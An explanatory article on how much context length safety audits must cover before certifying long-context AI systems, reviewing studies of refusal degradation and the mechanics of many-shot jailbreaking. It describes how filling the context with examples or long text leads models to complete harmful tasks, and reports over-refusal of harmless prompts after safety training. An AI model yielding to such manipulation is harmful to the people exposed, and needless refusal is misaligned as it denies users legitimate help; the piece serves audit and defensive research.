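# How much context length a safety audit must cover before a long-context AI system is certified

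## What a safety audit certifies, and what fills a model's context

A language model is a program that takes a text and continues it. Companies build chat assistants, coding agents and customer-service systems on such models, and developers train the models to decline some requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. A safety audit checks whether that training works. The auditor, who may work for the developer, a customer or an outside body, gives the system test requests and judges its answers. If the results are good enough, the auditor may issue a certificate, a written statement that others, such as a hospital that wants to buy the system or the hospital's insurer, rely on without repeating the tests.

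*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) points out that safety evaluations have mostly used short prompts. Leading systems accept inputs as long as a 1,500-page book. If good results on short prompts carry over to long ones, an auditor needs to test very little of that length before certifying a system. If they don't, the auditor has to decide which lengths to test, what to fill them with and how many trials to run, and make clear in the certificate what was not tested.

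### Tokens and the context window

Models read text in tokens, which can be single characters, short words such as "cat" or pieces of longer words. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives an average of about four characters per token, so 100 tokens make roughly 60 to 80 English words. The usual rule of thumb is three quarters of a word per token. The ratio varies with language and formatting, and two models may split the same file differently, so an auditor who needs an exact length has to count tokens with the tested model's own tokenizer, the program that splits the text.

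By the rule of thumb, a 30-word chat message is about 40 tokens, and a 100-page contract at 500 words a page is about 67,000 tokens. AI Toolbox (2026), a company that sells a browser extension for chat assistants, estimates that a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, enough for a 1,500-page technical manual or a medium-sized code repository. Agents, which are systems that use other software to work through a task in many steps, use tokens quickly. In Anthropic's *Kontextfenster mit 1 Mio. Tokens ist jetzt für Opus 4.6*, which announces wider access to a million-token window, one customer describes a coding agent that can use more than 100,000 tokens just searching logs, databases and source code.

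The context is everything the model reads before it answers: instructions, conversation, documents and tool output. The context window is the largest number of tokens that the developer says the model accepts. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had a window of about 2,000 tokens. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached a million in early 2024, and Meta later advertised ten million for Llama 4. By November 2026 a million was common. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup compiled from the vendors' own pages, lists one million tokens for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Google's four Gemini 4 models and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, and 1.05 million for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Some older models have smaller windows. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5* page lists 200,000 tokens each for that model and Claude Haiku 4.5.

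An advertised context window usually covers both input and output. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. Gemini 4's window of 1,048,576 tokens also covers both, and a reply that used its full default allowance of 65,536 would leave 983,040 for input. An auditor who uses the advertised window as the input length may therefore plan a test that the system will reject.

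The longest reachable input is the largest input that a user or third party can get into the deployed system, given its limits, and it varies by user and product. A Gemini model may accept about a million tokens through the API (the interface programmers use to send requests directly), but in the Gemini app its limit depends on the subscription: 32,000 tokens without a plan, 128,000 on the cheaper plan, and a million on the more expensive ones. Android Authority reported on users who found the app's context window smaller than the one Google advertised for the model, while Google's developer platform gave them the full length.

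Operators can also change such limits without changing the model. According to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, OpenAI raised the default context of GPT-6.1 Sol in two of its products, Codex and Work, from 272,000 tokens to 500,000 in October 2026 (*OpenAI宣布GPT-6.1 Sol默认上下文长度从272k提升至500k*, 2026). Users can still set the length by hand, up to a million tokens, so the new default affects how long ordinary sessions get but not the longest input those products allow. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux described the new default as well tested and as the best balance of experience and performance for most users. Auditors should treat this as a claim about usefulness, not as a safety result.

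### What fills the context, and who controls it

In a deployed system, the question a user types into a chat window is often the smallest part of the model's input.

| Part of the context | What it holds | Who controls the text |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions, descriptions of available tools | The operator, meaning the company that deploys the system; sometimes also the model's developer |
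| Conversation history | Earlier messages and the model's replies | The user and the model in a chat product; the caller alone in many API set-ups |
| Retrieved documents | Uploaded files, passages that a search pulls from a store | Whoever wrote the documents; the operator or user picks the collection |
| Tool output | Web pages, search results, program output, database records | Whoever runs the website or enters the data, often a stranger to both operator and user |
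| Memory and summaries | Notes from earlier sessions, condensed versions of older context | The model, working from all of the above |

Conversation history may not record a real exchange. In many API set-ups, the caller sends the entire conversation with each request, including the turns the model supposedly wrote, so anyone with the API key can write both sides. For an audit, all of that history is user input.

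Tool output makes up most of an agent's context, and it is the part the operator controls least. GPT-6 Astra's documentation lists web search, file search, a code interpreter, a hosted command line, computer control, and connections to outside servers among its supported tools. Each of these can bring in text that nobody at the operator has read. Memory then obscures where that text came from, because a sentence from an unknown web page can pass into a summary and afterwards look like the system's own note.

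Google Cloud's *Long context* lists several ways to manage a context window as it fills: replacing earlier content with a summary when the window is nearly full (compaction), moving material to a searchable database and fetching only the relevant passages, and filtering text out of the prompt. However, the page now recommends starting by putting everything in the window. Anthropic similarly promotes its million-token window as a way to keep the full trace of a long-running agent without lossy summaries. Pricing discourages this in some products but not others. OpenAI doubles the input price of a GPT-6 Astra request once the prompt passes 272,000 tokens, whereas Anthropic bills Fable 5.2 at one rate across the whole window. Under either pricing scheme, long contexts are becoming developers' first choice. Compaction also lets a session continue after the window fills, so the window size does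 not limit how much text has shaped the model's behaviour by the end of a long job.

### The standard refusal test

The usual way to check whether a model declines harmful requests goes as follows.

1. The auditor draws up a list of harmful requests, sorted into categories such as fraud or disinformation.
2. The auditor sends each request in a fresh conversation, as a single short prompt, with little or nothing else in the context.
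3. A grader, either a person or another model, judges each answer.
4. The auditor counts the answers of each kind and reports a percentage.

AgentHarm, a public benchmark for agents, is slightly more elaborate. Its public test set has 44 harmful tasks in eight categories. Each task comes in four versions, with or without a hint about which tool to use first and with or without detailed instructions, for a total of 176 samples. The tools imitate real ones, such as a search engine, so runs have no consequences outside the test. In the set-up that Hadeliya and colleagues built on AgentHarm, a language model flags refusals, and a separate score from 0 to 1 measures how much of the harmful task the agent completed, using criteria such as whether it called the right tools in the right order.

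Auditors report one of three rates, which readers easily confuse. The refusal rate is the share of test requests that the model declines. The safety rate is the share of answers that the grader judges safe, whether or not they are refusals. The attack success rate is the share of attempts to obtain harmful behaviour that succeed.

Suppose an auditor gives an agent 200 harmful requests. The agent refuses 150 of them, but in 5 of those cases it refuses only after carrying out a harmful step. It complies with the other 50, but 30 of those responses are harmless, for example because they give only general information. The refusal rate is 150 out of 200, or 75%. The safety rate is 87.5%, counting the 145 clean refusals and the 30 harmless responses. The attack success rate is 12.5%, counting the remaining 25 cases. A vendor free to choose among these three figures would probably report the 87.5%.

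The safety rate and the attack success rate add up to 100% in this example only because each request had one try. Attack researchers often allow several tries and count a request as broken if any of them works. If a single try succeeds 2% of the time and the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. An attack success rate in a certificate therefore means little without the number of tries.

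Another weakness of the refusal rate is that it counts every refusal, whatever the cause, so a broken system that declines everything scores 100%. A careful auditor therefore also checks that the system still answers harmless requests, called benign controls, under the same test conditions.

### From a sample to a range

A certificate that says "98% safe" rests on much narrower evidence than its readers are likely to assume, since they take it as a promise about the system in use, whatever people put into it. Let s(L) be the safety rate for inputs of L tokens, with everything else the same. The standard refusal test estimates s at about L = 40. Read naturally, the certificate implies that s(L) stays above some threshold for every L up to the longest reachable input. For GPT-3, with its 2,000-token context, this was already a modest extrapolation. With a million-token context, 40 tokens is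 0.004% of the range.

Generalizing from the sample to the range is sound if s(L) is flat or rises with length. An auditor can assume this or measure it. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models on simple non-safety tasks and found that performance became less reliable as inputs grew, which gives some reason to doubt the assumption. Experiments on refusals are needed to show whether they also become less reliable.

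Besides length, the kind of added text and its position can vary. The text can come before the request, like a record of past interactions, or after it, like information a user adds later. Hadeliya and colleagues used four kinds of text and both positions. GPT-6 Astra also has five settings for reasoning effort. Five lengths, four kinds of text, two positions and five settings make 200 combinations, and running AgentHarm's 176 samples once in each would mean grading 35,200 answers. No auditor will test every condition that a certificate seems to cover, so which conditions the auditor chooses and how honestly the certificate lists them matter as much as the percentage.

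A certificate must also make clear which system it covers, because an auditor can certify only a deployed configuration, meaning a model with particular instructions, tools, limits and safety filters (separate classifiers that screen inputs or outputs). *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) states that the two are the same underlying model and that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards against misuse. Fable is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A result for Fable on cybersecurity requests therefore gives a Mythos customer little information. Outside testers may not even know which configuration they are testing. Hadeliya and colleagues reached their models through commercial providers and could not fully separate the model's behaviour from any safety filter a provider had added.

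### Drift and attack

A system can fail in a long context even when nobody intends it to. For example, an agent might work on a company's files for hours and accumulate 400,000 tokens of logs and code in its context. It might then carry out a step that it would decline in a fresh conversation, such as copying customers' personal data to an outside address.

Someone may also fill the context on purpose. In many-shot manipulation, a user fills it with many examples of unwanted behaviour so that the model continues the pattern. This method relies on length, and the person using it chooses how much text to add and what it says, within the parts of the context they control. An API caller may control nearly all of the context, while the owner of a web page that an agent visits controls one stretch of tool output and has little influence over the rest.

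Accidental drift and deliberate misuse call for different statistics. Suppose 95% of a system's conversations are short and have a safety rate of 99.5%, and the other 5% are very long and have a safety rate of 80%. The average over all conversations is about 98.5%, which is a fair summary for accidental drift as long as the mix of lengths doesn't change. But an attacker who knows the system is weaker in very long conversations will use them every time, so the average doesn't describe deliberate misuse. The relevant statistic there is the lowest safety rate at any point up to the longest input an attacker can reach.

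An in-house tool that has a few dozen trusted users and reads nothing from outside the company might reasonably get a certificate that rests mainly on the average, but a public API cannot. The auditor can get the mix of lengths needed for the average from usage logs, but the logs are a poor guide to the worst point because they contain only what people have sent so far.

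## What refusal tests on short prompts show about long contexts

Three studies measured whether models still refuse requests as inputs grow longer. Most models that refuse a plainly stated harmful request in a short prompt also refuse it when tens of thousands of tokens of unrelated text surround it. But for other kinds of request, and for agents working through tasks, short-prompt results did not predict how much safety changed with length, and some models became safer while others became less safe.

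### The same instructions with and without a document

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared short and long inputs directly. Crowd workers searched the web for documents on sensitive subjects. For each document, they wrote instructions that might draw an unsafe answer. This produced 1,543 test cases, with documents averaging 5,424 words, or roughly 7,200 tokens. The subjects include illegal activities, biased opinions and political controversy, and the tasks include question answering, summarising and role-play. The researchers gave 16 models each instruction alone, as a short test would, and then with its document. An automated grader labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and it was right on 92% of 500 hand-checked samples.

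All 16 models scored lower with the document than without it. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model whose weights Meta publishes, fell from 74.2% safe to 13.4%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 89.9% to 77.7%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, but the comparison is still one of the cleanest available.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. With a document, Lu and colleagues ran each case twice, with the instruction before the document and then after it, and counted the case as safe only if both answers were safe. Without a document, each case had only one answer. If a document had no effect on Llama-3.1-8B, each answer would still be safe 74.2% of the time. If the two answers to a case were also independent, both would be safe in 0.742², or about 55%, of cases. Real answers to the same case probably resemble each other, which would bring the figure closer to 74.2%,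 so this calculation probably overstates the effect of the scoring rule. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for other models.

| Model | Instruction alone | With document, both answers safe | Expected if the document had no effect and the answers were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6% | 19.1% | 58.7% |
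| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 55.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 44.7% | 20.1% | 20.0% |

The scoring rule could explain most of Claude 3.5 Haiku's drop and all of Mixtral's, but it can't explain Llama's or Qwen's. Nine of the 16 models scored more than ten points below even the generous allowance. The short condition may also make the models look safer than they are, because an instruction to summarise or rewrite a document is hard to answer harmfully when the document is missing. An auditor who copies this design should report each placement separately and compare each with the short result.

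The order of the models changed too. Among the eight models with published weights, Llama-3.1-8B ranked second on instructions alone and seventh with documents, while Mixtral went from seventh to third. The rank correlation between the two orderings, which is 1 when they agree and about 0 when they are unrelated, is about 0.1 for these eight models. It is about 0.9 for the eight models available only through their developers' services, and the two Claude models ranked highest both with and without documents. A hospital choosing between Llama-3.1-8B and Mixtral on the short test would have picked Llama by a margin of 30 points, even though Llama was the less safe of the two with documents in the input.

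Lu and colleagues ran two smaller experiments to test whether the models did worse because the inputs were longer or because of what the documents contained. Each used four models from the GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 families. The first paired the instructions from 400 cases with random words, a document on a different subject, or the original document, all of the same length. Every model was least safe with the original document. The second used 200 cases with documents of more than 8,000 words and cut them to various lengths, keeping the most relevant passages first. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words and then hardly changed as the text grew. The Llama models kept getting worse with every increase, even though each addition was less relevant than the last. So the GPT-4o models seem to have reacted mainly to the subject matter, and the Llama models to length as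 well. A test with 500 words of relevant text would have found most of the drop in safety in the GPT-4o models but only the start of it in the Llama models.

### Agent tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of filler

Hadeliya and colleagues tested agents at much greater context lengths. They used AgentHarm's 44 harmful tasks in the easiest version, which includes both the hint and the detailed instructions, along with harmless tasks for comparison. They added 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of filler, which was either random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia articles on subjects related to the task, or descriptions of other tasks. All the models could do the tasks without filler, so a change in performance would be due to the filler. The researchers ran each condition at least three times.

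| Model | Advertised input limit | Refusals of harmful tasks as random filler grew | Harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million tokens | Rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens | Score fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million tokens | Fell from about 80% | Score fell to zero at 200,000 tokens |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 tokens | Very high throughout | Stable; not run beyond 10,000 tokens |
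| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 tokens | Fell slightly, then jumped near the limit | Score fell by about 10 points |

With the same filler, Grok's refusal rate therefore fell, another model's rose, and a third's hardly changed. The size of Grok's fall is uncertain because Hadeliya and colleagues give two figures for it. In their abstract, refusals drop from about 80% to about 10% at 200,000 tokens, but in their results section they drop by half, to about 40%. Out of 44 tasks, those rates correspond to about four and 18 refusals. An auditor can cite the fall, but should not use either figure as an estimate.

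It is hard to tell whether either change made the model safer or less safe. GPT-4.1-nano refused more harmful tasks as its performance on harmless ones halved, which looks at least partly like a general breakdown. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals, and *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that as the context grows, models increasingly decline to answer even questions with a false premise. Grok refused less but also completed less of the harmful work, because its scores on both harmful and harmless tasks collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. At long lengths, more of its refusals came after it had already called a tool.

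GPT-4.1-nano refused less at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, while its ability to do the tasks kept declining. An auditor who extrapolated from the results up to 200,000 tokens would have predicted more refusals.

The type and position of the filler also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano completed the most harmful work when the filler was fiction, followed by related Wikipedia text, random tokens, and descriptions of other tasks. Lu and colleagues found relevant documents the most dangerous, but by "relevant" they meant the material the instruction was about, while Hadeliya and colleagues chose related articles that would not help with the task. For both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok, performance on harmful tasks fell faster when the filler came after the task than when it came before.

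The study covers only four models, none from Anthropic, and only 44 tasks, so each task is worth more than two percentage points. Hadeliya and colleagues also break results down into eight categories of harm and find, for example, that GPT-4.1-nano's refusals rose earlier for financial fraud than for other subjects. But each category has only five or six tasks. Using the easy version of the tasks is reasonable for isolating the effect of filler, but performance might break down sooner on the harder versions, in which the agent has to plan for itself.

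### Requests the model reads and requests it has to infer

In a long context, emails, files and notes can together imply a harmful request that no single sentence states. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested whether models treat implied and stated requests alike. They took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public list, and tested 15 models on each in four conditions. In one condition, the context stated the request outright. In the other three, the context only implied the objective, and the model had to do progressively more reasoning to work it out. Each condition ran with no filler and in contexts of 16,000 and 64,000 tokens filled with text from books, for a total of 1,200 inputs per model.

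An automated grader scored each answer from 1 to 5, and Fu and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe only if it scored 5, meaning that it fully served the harmful objective. They therefore counted partly harmful answers as safe, along with answers from models that overlooked the request.

The table gives safety rates in the stated condition and in the simplest of the inferred ones.

| Model | Stated: no filler | Stated: 16,000 tokens | Stated: 64,000 tokens | Inferred: no filler | Inferred: 16,000 tokens | Inferred: 64,000 tokens |
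|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 75% | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81% | 84% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84% | 68% | 58% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 100% | 99% | 98% | 91% | 67% | 44% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 57% | 67% | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 55% | 33% | 3% | 2% |
| Average of all 15 | 100% | 96% | 95% | 60% | 46% | 45% |

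Most models' scores held up well on requests that the context stated in full. At 64,000 tokens, 11 of the 15 models still scored 96% or higher, and three more scored 91% or 92%. The exception was Gemini 3 Flash, which fell from 100% without filler to 55% at the longest length.

The average for inferred objectives was 60% before any filler was added, so most of the gap between stated and inferred requests doesn't come from length. Filler lowered the average by 14 points at 16,000 tokens and by only one more at 64,000. The two harder inferred conditions averaged 54% and 52% without filler, and 41% and 40% at the longest length. With 100 requests per condition, a difference of a few points between two entries could be chance, but the gaps between stated and inferred requests are far larger.

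Models' inability to connect the pieces of a long input explains little of the problem. Fu and colleagues built harmless versions of the inferred conditions and tested whether GPT-oss-20b, a smaller model in the same family as GPT-oss-120b, could work out the objective. At 64,000 tokens it did so in 95% to 100% of cases. In the hardest condition at that length, it worked out the harmless objective every time, but only 40% of its answers to the harmful versions were safe.

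In the same check, when the context stated a harmless objective outright, GPT-oss-20b's accuracy fell from 95% without filler to 75% at 64,000 tokens. If the model sometimes overlooks a harmless request in a long text, it may sometimes overlook a harmful one too, and the grader would record that as safe. Some of its 99% on stated harmful requests may therefore come from missing the request. An auditor can roughly estimate how often this happens by running a benign control at the same length.

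The amount of reasoning a model does before it answers also changed the effect of length. Fu and colleagues ran GPT-oss-120b at three effort settings and averaged the inferred conditions. Without filler, the safety rate was 72% at low effort and 92% at high effort. At 64,000 tokens, it was 12% at low effort and 63% at high effort. An operator who switched from high to low effort to save money would therefore lower the safety rate by 20 percentage points on short inputs and 51 on long ones.

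### What carries over from short tests

Refusal tests on short prompts give useful evidence about long contexts, because a model that has learned to decline a plain request for help with a crime mostly still declines when the request comes after the full text of a novel. One 64,000-token input uses as many tokens as 1,600 prompts of 40 tokens, so short tests can cover many more subjects and phrasings for the same money. They also let an auditor compare models and versions on equal terms, and most conversations with many chat products are short. Developers have become good at training models to pass these tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, kept high rates of harmless answers to single harmful requests while refusing few benign ones.

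Lu and colleagues also found large drops on instructions that were mostly explicit. GPT-4o mini appears in both studies, which helps to explain the difference. It was 97% safe on stated requests at 64,000 tokens in the tests by Fu and colleagues, but 37.1% safe at about 7,200 tokens in the tests by Lu and colleagues. Fu and colleagues used AdvBench, which consists of blatant requests that developers have known about for years. The study by Lu and colleagues also includes biased opinions and political controversy, where GPT-4o mini was only 64.2% safe without any document. Its documents were about the subject of the instruction, it required two safe answers instead of one, and its graders used a different standard for safety. A safety rate at a given length means little unless the reader knows the type of request, the type of surrounding text and the counting rule.

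An auditor can therefore use short-prompt results only to predict how a model will handle the same stated requests in long, unrelated text. Even this prediction needs a check for each model, because all 15 models scored 100% on short prompts, including Gemini 3 Flash, the only one that did not hold up in long text. The check is inexpensive. Running the 100 stated requests once at 64,000 tokens takes about 6.4 million input tokens, and it would have exposed Gemini 3 Flash's problem.

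Outside that narrow form, the data don't support any particular safety margin that an auditor could subtract from a short-test score to account for length. In the simplest inferred condition, scores fell by an average of 15 points between no filler and 64,000 tokens, but GPT-oss-120b dropped by 47 while Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gained 12. A 15-point margin would have overstated GPT-oss-120b's safety by 32 points, and a 47-point margin would have put every model in the study below 50%, including Claude Haiku 4.5, whose score barely changed. Certifying the few models that rank highest on short inputs doesn't work either, because GPT-oss-120b tied for first in this condition without filler and came ninth at 64,000 tokens.

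Safety may fail to carry over to long contexts because, as Hadeliya and colleagues suggest, developers train mostly on short sequences, so a long task is unlike anything the model has practised on. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a related idea by training models, in a different paper also called *LongSafety*. Combining ordinary short safety examples with general training on long documents improved safety on 32,000-token inputs only a little. Long safety examples worked better. To rule out a difference in subject matter, they removed the long context from those examples but kept the same questions and answers, and the benefit shrank. The test was multiple choice and the models were small ones from 2024 and early 2025, so the result may not hold for the largest current systems. Still, it is evidence against the idea that developers can train for safety on short prompts and for length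 separately and expect the two to combine.

Fu and colleagues found a similar limit when they compared two methods for making reasoning models safer on a small model derived from Qwen. Both methods raised the model's safety rate on stated requests from 72% to 100%. When the model had to infer the objective, 18% of its answers were still unsafe with one method and 45% with the other. The trained models also refused 36% to 41% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, up from 1.6%. A developer who trains until the standard test reads 100% can therefore end up with a model that refuses too much in ordinary use and still gives unsafe answers when it has to infer the objective.

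So a short test gives better grounds for withholding a certificate than for issuing one. If a system fails on short prompts, the auditor can stop there, because users will send it short prompts. A better result at greater length would not change that decision, and could come from the kind of breakdown seen in GPT-4.1-nano. If the system passes, the auditor has learned that it recognises harmful requests, but still has to test long inputs and unstated objectives. None of the three studies covers many-shot manipulation or the gradual loss of safety over many turns that *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) describes.

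### Models released since mid-2026

Newer models have narrowed some of these gaps. The best evidence is on stated and inferred harm, not on length. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests computer-use agents on 600 ordinary office jobs, such as booking a spa session for a client. In the spa example, one page says that the session is in a 40 °C hot tub, and another says that the client is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Neither page mentions a conflict, so the agent has to notice it and stop, ask or choose something else. In a second version of each job, the user states the hazard in one sentence, and in a third, the details are changed so that the job is safe.

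Open-weight models and several large commercial ones, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3, made the harmful booking in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs when they had to put the facts together themselves, and in 1.1% to 22.0% when the user stated the hazard. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which Zhou and colleagues tested in five configurations, never exceeded 3.6% even when nobody stated the hazard. Three of those configurations kept the rate low partly by doing less, completing only 24.2% to 65.5% of the safe bookings, compared with 91.8% to 99.6% for the models that did badly on harm. GPT-6.1 Sol at low effort was the one that combined a low rate of harm (3.6%) with useful work (83.6% of safe bookings). The jobs usually took 11 or 12 steps, so they do not test long contexts or show whether the caution would last through a day's work.

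OpenAI similarly describes GPT-6 Astra as safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the risk comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request. OpenAI is comparing two of its own models, and an auditor can't derive a safety rate at any given context length from that comparison.

One recent experiment does vary the amount of context, using a model from 2026. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of security work that ranges from explaining a software flaw, which models should help with, to writing a working attack, which they should refuse. Each stage normally starts with an empty context. In an appendix experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra instead carried its earlier work forward, which added about 330,000 tokens in one stage. Correct refusals fell by 3.9 points over 50 tasks. A change that small on so few tasks could easily be chance, and the paper calls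 for more runs and more models. The result is at least weak evidence that a current model doesn't collapse at that length the way Grok 4 Fast did in 2025.

Most of the range of context lengths remains untested. Fu and colleagues' longest contexts would fill about 7% of GPT-6 Astra's 922,000-token input limit, and the 200,000 tokens of filler that Hadeliya and colleagues used for most of their work would fill about 22%. The only result in these studies from near the top of a million-token window is at 800,000 tokens, for GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from April 2025.

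## How repeated examples in the context change a model's behaviour

Most of the filler in the studies above, such as novels and Wikipedia articles, made the input longer without showing the model how an assistant should or shouldn't behave. A context full of worked examples can change a model's behaviour, because models learn tasks from examples. A user can therefore put examples in a single input that teach the model to stop refusing.

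### Learning a task from examples

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input, without further training. If a user pastes in a list of English words, each followed by its French translation, and ends with one more English word, the model will usually supply the French without being asked. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) used a harder task of this kind. Each example was a row of 16 ones and zeros followed by a row of the words "evens" and "odds", and the model had to work out the rule. The model did better with more examples, up to a point.

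Examples in the context can override what a model learned in training. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences from financial news, each labelled positive, neutral or negative, but with the labels swapped around. The model at first used the labels' ordinary meanings, but it adopted the swapped ones as the examples accumulated.

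A few examples in the prompt can help a model as much as further training. *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (2026) covers languages with little written material. Google's Gemma 3 27B translated English into Efik, a Nigerian language, slightly better with 25 examples in its prompt than a version that had extra training on the task and no examples. The scores were 28.4 and 27.3 on a 100-point scale of similarity to a reference translation. When the examples were Bible verses, adding more stopped helping or made the translations worse, while adding more examples from the same kind of text as the test kept improving them. *AdapShot* (2026) reports a similar decline on multiple-choice questions, where Llama-3.1-8B scored 76% with 256 examples and 73% with 512.

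### Why examples can undo a refusal

Safety training makes a model very likely to refuse a harmful request when the context is empty, but it does not remove in-context learning. When the context shows an assistant answering one harmful question after another, each exchange is evidence about what kind of text this is and how the assistant in it behaves. After enough of these exchanges, the most likely continuation is another harmful answer.

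Bigelow and colleagues turned this idea into a formula. They treat the model as weighing two possibilities, that the assistant in the text has a certain trait or that it does not. The log-odds of the trait (the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of its absence) after n examples are

log-odds = b + γ·n^(1−δ)

Here b is the log-odds before any examples, which is strongly negative for behaviour that training has suppressed. The number γ sets how much the examples count, and δ, between 0 and 1, makes each example count for a little less than the one before. (Bigelow and colleagues write α for δ, but α has another meaning below.)

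With made-up values of b = −8, γ = 1 and δ = 0.5, the unwanted answer has a probability of 0.03% with no examples, 1.8% with 16, 50% with 64 and 98% with 144. The probability rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. If safety training lowered b to −16, the probability would still reach 50%, but at 256 examples instead of 64.

Bigelow and colleagues found this S-shape in Llama-3.1-8B on yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy and narcissism, with up to 128 examples. When they fitted the formula, they held back measurements at some strengths of a separate intervention on the model's internal state, and the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with those measurements. They didn't hold back larger numbers of examples, so the correlation doesn't show that the formula can predict behaviour at lengths nobody has tested.

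### The power law

The Anthropic paper *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) started this line of work with tests on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. Each test input contained examples of an assistant behaving badly, followed by a final question. The tests covered harmful requests, yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, and ordinary questions to which the unwanted response was an insult. Developers have since replaced all five models, so the success rates are out of date, but later work still builds on the shape of the curves relating those rates to the number of examples.

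The method never worked on Claude 2.0 with five shots but worked consistently with 256. On the personality questions, about 128 shots were enough for all five models. On harmful requests, Anil and colleagues tested prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens, and the share of harmful answers had not levelled off.

They found that the following formula describes the trend:

−E[log P] = C·n^(−α) + K

- **n** is the number of shots.
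- **P** is the probability that the model gives the unwanted answer. E stands for the average over many test questions, so the left side is the average negative log-probability. Its unit is the nat, and x nats correspond to a probability of e^(−x). At 0 nats the answer is certain, and larger values make it less likely.
- **C** sets how unlikely the answer is when there are few examples. At one shot the average is C + K.
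- **α** sets how quickly the average falls as shots are added. If K is 0 and both axes of a graph are logarithmic, the curve is a straight line with slope −α.
- **K** is a floor. The average never falls below K, however many shots the input contains.

This relationship is called a power law. The researchers found similar curves on six public question sets unrelated to harm, including trivia, logic and common-sense reasoning. They concluded that many-shot manipulation probably works through the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. If so, a developer may struggle to remove one without damaging the other. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger values of α and needed fewer shots.

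Part of the original Anthropic team reproduced the basic trend on a public benchmark with separately written code. Bigelow and colleagues and Ackerman and Panickssery also found it in Llama-3.1-8B, but both groups used small models and no more than 128 shots. Only Bigelow and colleagues are independent of the original team, because Panickssery also co-wrote *Many-shot Jailbreaking*.

### What a test at eight shots misses

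The numbers in this table are illustrative and do not describe any real model. They assume α = 0.5, K = 0 and C ≈ 34, chosen to give 12 nats at eight shots.

| Shots | Average in nats | Probability of the unwanted answer | Expected unwanted answers in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 0.0006% | 0.006 |
| 32 | 6 | 0.25% | 2.5 |
| 128 | 3 | 5% | 50 |
| 512 | 1.5 | 22% | 223 |

Every fourfold increase in shots halves the negative log-probability of an unwanted answer, so the probability rises from about one in 160,000 at eight shots to more than one in five at 512. An auditor who ran 1,000 trials at eight shots would have a 99.4% chance of seeing no unwanted answers. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that 256 shots take about 32,000 tokens, or 125 tokens each. At that size, eight shots take 1,000 tokens and 512 take 64,000, a small part of a million-token window.

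An auditor can see a trend in log-probabilities before any test run fails. A fall in negative log-probability from 12 nats to 6 between eight and 32 shots is easy to measure, but measuring the matching rise in the success rate, from almost nothing to 0.25%, would take thousands of trials. Extrapolating from a few short lengths is unreliable because the result depends heavily on the formula. For the measurements above, the power law with α = 0.5 and K = 0 predicts a 5% success rate at 128 shots. Bigelow and colleagues' formula, with δ = 0.5 and fitted to the same two measurements, predicts more than 99%. Both formulas have matched real data within the tested ranges. An auditor therefore has to measure at long lengths, and a later section works out how to space them.

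The table also simplifies by treating an average log-probability as if it were a success rate. Converting the average back into a probability understates the success rate whenever questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a model gives the unwanted answer to one question 50% of the time and to another 0.0012% of the time. The negative log-probabilities are 0.7 and 11.3 nats, and their average of 6 converts to a probability of 0.25%. The real success rate across the two questions is about 25%, a hundred times higher, and someone who can choose the question gets 50%.

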